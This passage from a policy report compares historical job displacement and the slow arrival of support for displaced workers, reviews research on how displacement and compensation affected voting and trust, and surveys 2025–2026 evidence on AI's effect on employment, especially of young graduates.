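Finally, hardly anyone disputed the cause. The Department of Labor reported that when unemployment claims first jumped, nearly every state that commented on its figures cited the virus. Governments had ordered many of the closures, so few people could blame the workers. Workers who lose jobs to software would face arguments about whether the software, a weak economy or a badly run company was responsible, much as factory workers did when they applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

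Even in the pandemic, states struggled to apply rules about why claimants were not working. The self-employed scheme required claimants to have a reason related to COVID-19 and to reconfirm that it still applied. In the inspector general's sample of 98 people on the scheme, 28 had received money without reconfirming.

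## The cases compared

In 2020 American unemployment payments took weeks to start. In most of the earlier cases, displaced workers waited years for support meant for them, or never got any. The exceptions were cases where a law or union agreement was already in place when the job losses began. In the table, an asterisk marks a weak figure, one based on rough counts, a model or a debatable starting date.

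| Case | Yearly rate of job loss | Time to first support aimed at those affected | Reach of that support | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English handloom weavers | 9.0%* (1831–50) | Never | None; parish relief only | Weavers, whose pay fell long before their numbers did |
| English threshers | Unknown | Never | None; Parliament cut parish relief in 1834 | Farm labourers, in winter |
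| American telephone operators | 1.7% (1930–40); 8.9% for young operators | Never | None | Operators over 25 |
| American farm workers | 1.0% (1920–40); 2.7–4.4% (1940–70); 9.0% for nonwhite tenants (1940–59) | 31 years* for pensions, 58* for unemployment insurance | Unemployment insurance only on larger farms | Southern tenants and sharecroppers, especially Black families |
| American soft-coal miners | 8.6% (1950–60); 14.0% in the first four years | 11 years* | Small; no good count | Miners and their towns |
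| American factory workers, 1953–66 | Well under 1% | 9 years* | Small; no good count | People looking for a first factory job |
| Pacific longshoremen | 1.1% (1960–70) | None; the union negotiated it in advance | All fully registered men | Casual workers and recruits, who had no guarantee |
| American factory workers facing Chinese imports | 3.1% (2000–07); 4–5%* in North Hickory | Law in place since 1962; payments often came months or years after a layoff | About 46%* covered, under 18%* in training | Lower-paid workers and factory towns |
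| American production and office workers | 1.7% and 0.3% (2000–18) | Never | None; regular unemployment benefits reached 28% of the unemployed in 2019 | Workers laid off around 2009, and young people with little schooling |
| German factory workers | 0.9% (1994–2014), including 0.15%* from robots | Job protection already in law | Strongest where unions were strong | Entrants and machine operators |
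| American workers in the pandemic | About 12%* of insured jobs in three weeks | 38 to 63 days on average, depending on the scheme | 78 people on regular benefits for every 100 out of work | Taxpayers, and claimants whose payments came late |

Weavers, nonwhite tenants, miners and young telephone operators all lost jobs at about 9% a year for a decade or more. No large group in these cases declined faster for that long. Broad sectors, such as farming or manufacturing as a whole, lost 1% to 4% of their jobs a year even in bad periods.

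In these cases, the speed of job loss does not predict how long policy took to respond. Miners lost jobs far faster than farm workers and waited a fifth as long for a response, but the number of weavers fell as fast as the number of miners, and weavers never got one. The cases are too few to establish a general rule, and nearly all are American or English.

### How fast the whole labour market changed

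Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, compared eras with a measure they call churn. They sorted American jobs since 1880 into 20 occupation groups and calculated each group's share of all jobs at the start and end of each decade. Churn is the sum of the changes, with falls counted the same as rises:

churn = sum over groups g of |share of g at the end − share of g at the start|

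Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%. Together, these changes added 3.1 percentage points to churn.

The decades from 1940 to 1970 had the most churn. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 points, transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, and office and professional work grew quickly. The years 1880–1900 also had more churn than any decade of the computer era, though that figure covers twenty years because there are no usable census data for 1890. The 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest decades, and the 2000s were nearly as calm. *False Alarmism* (2017), by ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, measured churn from 1850 and also found it at a historic low.

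Churn was low from 2010 to 2019, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Extending the period to 2024 raised churn slightly more. The comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because these periods cover 12 and 14 years and most of the earlier ones cover ten. The pandemic also caused some of the change. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), the revised version of the paper, still describes 1990–2017 as less disruptive than any earlier period and leaves open whether the faster pace will last.

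Churn is a poor guide to how many people lost their jobs, because it measures changes in occupations' shares of employment. Retail sales workers fell from 7.5% of American jobs in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a decline of 2.7% a year. Their number fell by 850,000, or only about 1% a year, because employment in the rest of the economy was growing. Farming's share of jobs fell by 20–25% a decade for a century, or 2.2–2.8% a year, but the number of farm workers fell by only 1.0% a year between 1920 and 1940. Churn also rises when young people enter growing occupations, even if employers lay off nobody.

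Severe local losses can also occur when national churn is low, as it was in the 2000s. A furniture maker in North Hickory whose plant closed in that decade was worse off than many farmers' children who moved to the city in the 1950s, when churn was far higher.

### Why support came late

The damage from Chinese imports was hard to see because economists did not expect it, and the main evidence appeared only after the surge had levelled off. The gradual decline of office jobs was also easy to miss.

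Disputes over what caused job losses blocked help even when everyone could see the losses. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped nobody for its first seven years because applicants could not prove that imports had put them out of work. In 2020, nearly everyone agreed that the virus was responsible, and Congress acted within two weeks.

The telephone operators were too few and too scattered to make Congress act, even after the Women's Bureau described their problem in 1933. Size alone did not determine whether workers could force a response, however. The Pacific coast had only about 16,000 registered longshoremen, far fewer than there were operators, but they could close every port. England's handloom weavers were much more numerous, and some members of Parliament understood their plight. But the weavers had no power over employers who could buy power looms instead, and most of them could not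 vote.

Farm workers waited because Congress had deliberately excluded them in 1935, and no money could reach them until the law changed. Service workers waited until 2009 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, more because Congress had not updated the program than because it meant to exclude them.

Even a good law could fail to get help to people on time, as in 2020, when understaffed state agencies left millions of Americans waiting a month or more for unemployment benefits.

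These problems need different remedies. An automatic stabiliser open to anyone who loses a job avoids arguments about why they lost it, but it doesn't help people the law excludes or those whose state agency takes ten weeks to respond.

### What produced social insurance

Germany created the first national system of social insurance in the 1880s, under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck. Laws of 1883, 1884 and 1889 insured workers against sickness, workplace accidents, and disability and old age. The usual explanation, which *The political economy of social identity in 19th century Germany* describes as relatively uncontested, is that Bismarck wanted to weaken the socialist party by banning much of its activity and giving workers state benefits. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, also treats the laws as an attempt to win over the party's voters, but finds that the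 socialists gained votes from the reform, apparently because they took up social reform themselves and persuaded voters that it was their issue.

Job losses to machines were not the main reason for Germany's early social insurance laws, which did little for displaced workers. Someone who lost a job to a machine got nothing under them unless they were also ill, injured or old. Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927.

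Britain was the first country to make unemployment insurance compulsory nationwide, under Part II of the *National Insurance Act 1911*. It covered only certain trades. *National Insurance Against Sickness and Unemployment*, a contemporary explanation of the bill, lists building, construction of works, shipbuilding, mechanical engineering and the construction of vehicles, which employed 2.4 million adult workmen. According to the Health Foundation, the worker and the employer each paid 2½ pence a week, and an unemployed worker could draw 7 shillings a week for up to 15 weeks.

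The government chose these trades for the experimental scheme because employment in them rose and fell the most, according to EBSCO's *Great Britain Establishes Unemployment Benefits*. Shipyards and builders regularly laid people off and hired them again, so fifteen weeks of benefit could last until the next job. The scheme was much less suited to people whose trade was disappearing.

Ministers could add other trades, but cover became general only with the Unemployment Insurance Act of 1920. Morley describes the act as keeping the principles of 1911 and extending them widely. The encyclopedia article *Unemployment Insurance Act 1920* puts the number covered at over 11 million. The act excluded railway workers, civil servants, farm workers and domestic servants. Congress also excluded the last two groups fifteen years later. The 1920 act came 89 years after the number of handloom weavers began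 to fall.

### Imports and the British reforms

There is good evidence that job losses helped bring about the British reforms, but those losses came from foreign competition rather than automation. Scheve and Serlin (2022), in *The German Trade Shock and the Rise of the Neo-Welfare State*, studied the near doubling of imports from Germany between 1880 and 1910. They measured the exposure of parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales much as the China studies did, using 1881 employment in 94 industries.

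Each extra £1 of German imports per worker raised the share of people whom the census recorded as vagrants or unemployed by 15%, and the share in unskilled jobs by about 1.5%. After 1900 it also lowered the Conservative vote by about two percentage points, which was more than the margin of victory in 15% of contests between 1900 and 1910. The votes went mostly to the Liberals, who won in 1906 and passed laws on workplace injuries, old-age pensions, labour exchanges and national insurance over the next five years.

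Some leading Conservatives were offering tariffs against foreign goods, while the Liberals defended free trade and promised social reform. Voters in exposed places moved towards the Liberals, so protection from imports does not seem to have been their main aim. Liberal candidates in those places also wrote more about social reform in their campaign leaflets.

Scheve and Serlin argue that imports also changed how people thought about poverty. They counted words in 480 local newspapers and found that where imports rose, papers used neutral terms such as "unemployment" more often relative to "vagrancy" and "pauperism". Skilled workers with steady records were harder to blame for losing their jobs. This suggests the recognition lag is partly moral, since officials can see unemployment for decades before they accept that its cause lies outside the unemployed.

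The main weakness of the voting result is that exposure to imports had no clear link with the Conservative vote before 1900, and may even have raised it slightly. That fits the idea that voters responded only once the Liberals had something to offer. But some of the later swing may have been a return to normal after an unusually good Conservative result in 1900, as the researchers recognise. The unemployment scheme of 1911 also gave a large place to building, which faced little foreign competition, so imports may have helped elect the Liberals without deciding which workers they insured.

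Job loss was only one of several causes of the policy response. Scheve and Serlin write that the welfare state was not "monocausal". Controlling for trade union strength reduced their estimated effect somewhat but did not eliminate it. The right to vote did not change between 1885 and 1910, so it cannot explain why votes shifted more in some constituencies than in others. But about two-thirds of men already had it, compared with fewer than one in ten at the time of the Swing riots. Between the acts of 1911 and 1920, Britain fought a world war, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, and paid a temporary benefit to unemployed former soldiers and war workers. In the United States, unemployment insurance followed six years of depression, when people in every kind of job were out of work.

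*Does the Rise of China Lead to the Fall of European Welfare States?* (a 2021 discussion paper) describes two opposing effects of trade on support for social insurance. Imports make jobs less secure, so people want more insurance, but they can also make people poorer, which can reduce political support for it. This may be one reason Chinese competition did not produce a British-style wave of reform in the United States.

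### Did growth do more than any programme?

Many economists would instead conclude from these cases that most people recovered because new jobs appeared, and that government programmes hardly mattered. Esposito and Zhang cite research finding that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also calculate that between 1982 and 1998 new firms created 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of nearly a million a year.

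Unemployment was mostly low between 1945 and 1970, the decades of greatest churn, which also supports this view. Summers told the Harvard Gazette that the spread of keyboards, which reduced the need for dedicated typists, was "a very big structural change that the economy managed". In the 1960s, the booming economy reduced unemployment far more than the new retraining courses did. Young women in cities that lost telephone operator jobs found other work without any programme.

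However, older operators who already held the jobs did much worse in the same cities, and the 1960s boom did not bring back the mining jobs of Appalachia. New jobs often went to different people or opened in different places.

New jobs came later than the losses. Esposito and Zhang measured each industry's exposure to automation by how closely its work matched the automation patents of the 1980s. By 1982, in industries with exposure one standard deviation above average, older firms had lost jobs equal to an extra 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, while newer firms had made up less than 1%. The newer firms seem to have made up more of the gap by 1998, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

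Whether growth helps displaced workers also depends on which jobs it creates. At the Chicago Booth event, Hurst contrasted farm workers, who could move into factories without learning many new skills, with the roughly 2 million men who have left the workforce as manufacturing shrank over the past 25 years. Timing matters too. In the cities where the Depression was worst, even young women lost out when the telephone exchange switched to dial.

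In these cases, growth clearly did more than any programme for people entering the workforce and for total employment. The comparison is not a fair test of what programmes could do for people already in declining jobs, because most of those workers had none. The best evidence on what they might have gained comes from wage insurance, which raised displaced older workers' earnings and probably paid for itself.

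## What displacement and late support did to politics

Displaced workers who got little or no help sometimes protested or rioted. Those with the right to vote could vote against the government or for a radical party, and many people lost trust in politicians. At worst, discontent can help bring down a system of government.

These outcomes differ greatly in seriousness. Political stability means that a system of government continues without a violent or unconstitutional break, so a governing party can lose badly, even to radicals, without making the country unstable.

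### Effectiveness and legitimacy

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset distinguished a government's effectiveness from its legitimacy, which helps to tell a bad election result from a threat to democracy. Effectiveness is how well a government performs in the eyes of most citizens and of powerful groups such as the army. Legitimacy is citizens' belief that their system of government has the right to rule.

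Lipset argued that a legitimate political system can survive a period of failure because citizens blame the people in office and replace them. A system that many citizens have never accepted depends entirely on its performance. His main evidence was the Depression of the 1930s. Large and powerful groups rejected the German and Austrian republics, which had performed reasonably well in the late 1920s but became dictatorships after their economies collapsed. Britain and the United States also had mass unemployment but remained democracies. Lipset thought that generations of success could build legitimacy and that repeated or prolonged failure could erode it.

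Jansen (2023), in *When Trust Becomes a Luxury*, points out that citizens expect a democracy to provide economic security, among other things, and confidence in institutions falls when the economy visibly deteriorates. Leaving displaced workers without support is therefore a failure of effectiveness, but it is harder to say whether it also damages legitimacy.

### Riots by people without a vote

Most of the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century could not vote. They included the Luddites, the weavers of 1826 and the Swing rioters, whose violence may have helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen report that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1811–13, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808. They also ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers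 had been able to vote.

Few, if any, American or German factory workers smashed robots or computers. Unlike the farm labourers of 1830, they had votes, and many had unions and unemployment benefits. They were also much richer, so it is hard to know which of these differences prevented similar violence. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found more unrest in European countries after governments cut their budgets between 1919 and 2008. They concluded that the economic downturns that often came with the cuts were not the main reason.

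### Chinese imports and American elections

The most thorough evidence on voting comes from the China shock. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020, *Importing Political Polarization?*) used the same measure of import exposure and the same kind of instrument as the studies of factory jobs. Because congressional districts cut across commuting zones, the researchers divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each within one county and one district, and gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone.

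The table compares a place more exposed than three-quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. The last column is the t-value, the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually want a t-value of about 2 or more before ruling out chance.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–12 | +5.2 points | 2.0 |
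| Campaign money from left-wing donors, 2002–10 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Campaign money from moderate donors, 2002–10 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Campaign money from right-wing donors, 2002–10 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Turnout in House elections, 2002–10 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–10 | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
| Chance that the district elected a Republican, 2002–10 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–16 | +1.0 point | 1.9 |

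Most of these t-values are close to 2, so no single result is very firm. Autor and colleagues rely on the overall pattern and call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

Republicans won more House seats in exposed districts without winning a larger share of the vote. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost some in safe Republican ones without losing those seats. The new seats went mainly to conservative Republicans, and moderate Democrats lost the most.

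The reaction also varied with a place's racial makeup. Where non-Hispanic white people were a minority of adults, more exposed places became about 21 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat, again at the expense of moderate Democrats. Only 62 of the study's 432 districts fit that description, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely.

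Exposed districts were no more likely to elect a Republican in 2004, 2006 or 2008. That changed in 2010, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, helped elect many new Republicans to Congress. By then the import surge was nearly over. About four-fifths of the long-run shift in news audiences towards Fox had already happened by 2008.

Che, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, studied 25 years of voting and found that counties more exposed to the 2000 trade opening with China moved towards the Democrats in the 2000s, compared with the 1990s. That advantage disappeared after the rise of the Tea Party. They attribute both changes to the parties' positions on trade. House Democrats voted for trade protection much more often than Republicans did in the 2000s, while the two parties voted alike on trade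 in the 1990s and 2010s.

The two studies disagree about presidential elections, but both suggest that import competition did not always push voters towards the same side. In Britain before 1910, places hit by German imports also moved towards the party that was offering them something, the Liberals.

Evidence on individuals gives less support to the idea that job losses changed votes. Researchers who repeatedly surveyed the same Americans and matched them to trade-related layoffs found that people more exposed to layoffs became more protectionist. But this change had little or no connection with how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020.

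### Robots and the vote for Trump

In a similar study of robots, Frey and colleagues compared the growth in each commuting zone's exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 2012 and 2016. They controlled for unemployment, race, schooling, manufacturing, routine jobs and Chinese imports, and compared only counties within the same state. Their preferred method used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument, to exclude recent local shocks.

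By this estimate, each extra robot per thousand workers raised Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points relative to Mitt Romney's in 2012. The estimated gain was about 0.9 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th.

Frey and colleagues then calculated what would have happened with fewer robots. With 10% less growth in exposure, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. With 95% less, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency. But her calculated lead in Pennsylvania is only 0.01% of the vote, and without Pennsylvania Trump would still have won. The model's estimates are too uncertain to support a conclusion based on such a small margin. The simple comparison with the same controls gives 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3, and a second instrument, based on European robots, gives 6.8 points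 with a standard error almost as large.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the fall in the share of people with jobs was less than a third as large as this change in votes. If both figures are right, most of the voters who switched had not lost a job to a robot. They may have been reacting to lower pay or to what happened to their neighbours. Or the places that installed the most robots, many of them car-making areas, may have turned to Trump for some other reason. Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign, though he promised to bring back mining and factory jobs.

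### Robots and the European radical right

Counties contain both winners and losers from automation, so county averages can hide the people who lost. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) avoids this problem by studying individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

To measure a person's exposure to automation, Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs someone with that person's background would probably have held before robots spread. They didn't rely on the person's current job because a machine may already have pushed them out of a better one. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

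People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th percentile, according to the three researchers' university, Bocconi. That is a large difference, given that these parties averaged only about 5% support in the sample. The gap varied by place, and in the North region of France in 2002, where exposure was unusually unequal, it reached 6.5 points between the most and least exposed people.

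The link remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status. However, the measure of exposure depends partly on personal characteristics such as skill, and less educated people may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The result depends on how well the researchers separated those reasons from the effect of exposure to robots.

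### Unemployment and trust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from a recession. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, but the rate soon fell again in Germany while it passed 20% in Greece and Spain. In *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017) compared European regions and found that where unemployment rose more, trust in national and European political institutions fell more and populist parties gained votes.

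Falling trust might itself damage a local economy, or a third factor might harm both. Algan and colleagues therefore used construction's share of each region's economy before the crisis as an instrument, because the places that had built the most in the boom lost the most when it ended. The results still suggested that unemployment was a substantial cause of distrust and populist voting.

Rising unemployment made little or no difference to how much people trusted one another, and it was not linked to distrust of the police or the United Nations, according to VoxEU. People seem to have lost trust mainly in the politicians and institutions they held responsible for the economy. In Lipset's terms, this looks more like a judgement on effectiveness than a rejection of the whole system.

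Anelli and colleagues found something closer to a problem of legitimacy. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy as well as with the government. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that exposed people felt less able to influence politics. However, people dissatisfied with how democracy is working may still want to live in a democracy, so even this dissatisfaction is only indirect evidence about legitimacy.

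### Does support soften the reaction?

If unemployment and displacement make voters angrier, prompt help might reduce that anger. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offers the best test of this because it reached some displaced workers and missed others. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) matched eight years of workers' applications for trade-related help with county election results. Voters punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, and most of all when employers had moved the work abroad.

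Between 2000 and 2004, this reaction was weaker in places where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for TAA. Nationally, trade-related job losses reduced the incumbent's vote share by about 0.2 points in 2004, according to the political science blog Good Authority. Certification could therefore have changed the national result by only a fraction of a point, though it mattered more in towns that had lost many jobs.

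Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that in the 2016 election, Trump did worse in counties where the government had approved more TAA petitions. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a study by Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that TAA responded less well to job losses after the 1990s, and that places where it responded least had larger increases in voting for Trump.

TAA also seems to have reduced demands for tariffs. Companies and unions can ask the government for antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc found fewer such requests in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions, after accounting for import competition. The pattern held within the steel industry, which uses antidumping duties heavily.

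Members of Congress appear to respond to compensation as well. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) covers votes on eleven free trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. A member whose district could expect one standard deviation more Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) money was more than 3 percentage points more likely to vote in favour.

Politics also affects who gets help, which seriously complicates these comparisons. Kim and Pelc, in *Who Gets Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, examined 36,646 petitions from 1990 to 2007, along with legislators' votes and speeches about TAA. In districts whose representatives criticised the programme, fewer workers applied for it, and more seem to have ended up on disability benefits. The difference appeared even between districts whose representatives belonged to the same party.

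Such districts might well have moved towards Trump anyway, so part of the link between weak TAA and his vote could reflect local politics that predated the layoffs. Petitions also show where TAA money went more accurately than earlier estimates did. Kim and Pelc calculate that TAA responded to Chinese imports 1.7 to 3.3 times as strongly as Autor and colleagues had estimated. The earlier estimate was 23 cents per person for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, so even 3.3 times as much would be 76 cents, compared with about $8 in disability benefits.

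Thiemo Fetzer studied the welfare cuts that began in Britain in 2010 and found that districts that lost more in benefits moved further towards the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. Leave won the 2016 referendum by 51.9% to 48.1%, and Fetzer concluded that Remain might have won without the cuts.

The cuts fell hardest on poorer places, which may have been turning against the EU for other reasons. Fetzer partly addresses this problem with evidence on individuals, which shows that tenants who lost housing benefit in 2013 because they had a spare bedroom became more likely to support the party.

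Jane Gingrich tested the idea directly for automation in a 2019 comparison of rich democracies. Workers in routine jobs were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, and more generous social spending did little to prevent this. The free-market Cato Institute is also sceptical of Kim and Pelc's findings on tariffs, and says that if the goal of TAA was to win support for trade, it has failed.

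These results can be partly reconciled. Losing a benefit is easy to notice and to blame on a government, whereas people may take long-standing social spending for granted. TAA also explicitly links job losses to imports and pays a particular group for them, unlike general social spending. Economic shocks may also change what people want from government. Autor and colleagues cite a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which these shocks lead people to identify with their nation or culture instead of their class. The losers then want more protection from foreigners and less redistribution, so offering them money would not meet their demands.

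On balance, the American and British evidence suggests that giving or withdrawing support changes some votes. It is much weaker evidence that a generous welfare state keeps voters from turning to the radical right when automation removes routine jobs.

### Status, culture and the share that economics explains

The political scientist Diana Mutz followed the same American voters from 2012 to 2016. She found that support for Trump was strongly connected with changes in how much they felt their group's status was threatened, but not significantly connected with changes in their personal finances. If she is right, researchers who study factory closures may be looking at the wrong cause.

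*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* lists three limits to this result. The result concerns one candidate in one election. It covers changes in people's finances over four years, whereas an occupation can decline for decades. A machinist whose pay had been falling behind since 1990 might report no new hardship between 2012 and 2016. The result also relies on people's own perception of threat. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data and argued that they cannot cleanly separate economic motives from fear of losing status.

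The economic and cultural explanations may also describe one process. *Voices from the margins* reviews research in which the declining social standing of manual workers creates status anxiety that radical parties exploit. The European evidence is hard to explain by culture alone, because the robot study still found an effect after controlling for status threat, and Algan and colleagues found little connection between unemployment and attitudes to immigrants.

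Yotam Margalit, whose own work linked layoffs to votes, raised a different objection in 2019. He argued that economic shocks can decide an election while explaining only a small part of populist support. The figures from Frey and colleagues illustrate his point. Exposure in the average county rose by 0.82 robots per thousand workers. At 1.3 points for each additional robot per thousand workers, that comes to about 1.1 points of Trump's vote. Republicans gained 5.9 points in the average county, so robots would explain less than a fifth of the gain and a tiny part of the total vote.

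Trump's combined margin in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 was about 78,000 votes. Autor and colleagues calculated that Clinton would have won those states if Chinese imports had grown half as much, though they called the exercise restrictive. In an election that close, many different causes could each have changed the winner.

Researchers who favor economic explanations mostly accept that these account for only part of the radical right's rise. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* quotes the European robot study's researchers describing that rise as "inherently multi-causal". Stanig suspects that workers turned right rather than left partly because trade unions had declined. The small estimates may also be incomplete, because they compare more exposed places or people with less exposed ones. They therefore miss any effect on the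 whole country, such as a general fear of losing work or a party that changes its message everywhere.

### How close any of this came to breakdown

This research comes closest to the fall of a democracy in its work on Germany in the early 1930s. Research cited in *Climate of Hate* found that the unemployed tended to vote for extreme parties, both Nazi and Communist, in 1932. But later work found the link only in the elections of 1932 and 1933, not in 1930, when the Nazis first won a large share of the vote.

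Germany's national unemployment insurance was less than three years old in March 1930, when the governing coalition collapsed over how to pay for the rising number of claims. That coalition was the republic's last government with a parliamentary majority, and later chancellors ruled largely by emergency decree. However, a slump had put most of the claimants out of work, and many Germans had rejected the republic from its beginning.

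Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared elections in many countries between the wars and found that long downturns increased the vote for far-right parties opposed to the system of government. The effect was greatest where democracy was young, which fits Lipset's argument. The modern studies cover older democracies and find much smaller effects, typically between a fraction of a percentage point and a few points of the vote. They also find lower trust in parliaments and governments. None of them shows a democracy falling because machines, computers or imports displaced its workers.

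## How fast AI is displacing workers so far

By late 2026, artificial intelligence had not caused mass unemployment on the scale of the 1930s. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of people out of work fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. Total payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000.

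Payrolls and unemployment can fall together when few new people are looking for work. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force grew by 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. With growth this slow, an average gain of 58,000 jobs a month over six months was enough to lower the unemployment rate. Berger considers the single month of job losses mostly noise.

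Finding a new job was harder than one would expect from the unemployment rate. The Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026) reports that the hiring rate in June was 8% below its pre-pandemic level, though 2% above the near-record lows of a year earlier. When employers neither hire nor lay off workers, people leaving school or university struggle to find a first job, even though people already in work keep theirs.

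A study in Denmark also found no significant effect on wages or hours, according to a business guide by Digital Applied (2026). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms as AI tools spread in 2023 and 2024. AI models were much weaker then, so the study is poor evidence about 2026.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

Most studies start from AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is being used to do. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while home health aides are not.

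In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and counted the workers in each using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, covers November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Over that period, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed about 19% fewer young people than if they had grown as fast as the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of that shortfall is lost jobs, and the rest is missed growth.

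Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Their employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rose where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers also fared worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well.

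The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) follows graduates instead of occupations. Orr, Tucker and Warren measured each college major's exposure to generative AI by the exposure of the jobs its recent graduates held before the technology spread. New graduates of the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

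A fall in graduates' employment is more worrying than a fall in employment in one group of occupations. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators generally found other jobs, but some graduates exposed to AI seem not to have, at least at first.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The institute's researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed.

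The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 1.9% yearly growth of 2015–19 and found a shortfall of about 3 million. Neither figure is a count of displaced workers, since most of the missing jobs never existed. Only the 700,000 are jobs that employers had and then cut, and that figure is a net change.

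### Studies that find little change

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for an effect on new graduates to be visible. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers because graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

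The unemployment rate of young graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. This made the rate almost two points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab measured the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, much as Deming and colleagues did for earlier eras. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they report that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their record ends in August 2025.

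California publishes a monthly count of unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs in claims through May 2026, and exposed workers did not make up a significantly larger share of claims than before the pandemic. By September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure of exposure. But claims from exposed workers with degrees rose after 2022 and stayed high, as did claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and the technology industry.

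### Why the results differ

Many of these results can be true together because the studies measure different things. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a teacher instead, employment in occupations exposed to AI falls but unemployment does not rise.

The occupational mix is also too broad to pick up a change among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in their employment would equal only 1.4% of all jobs in the sample.

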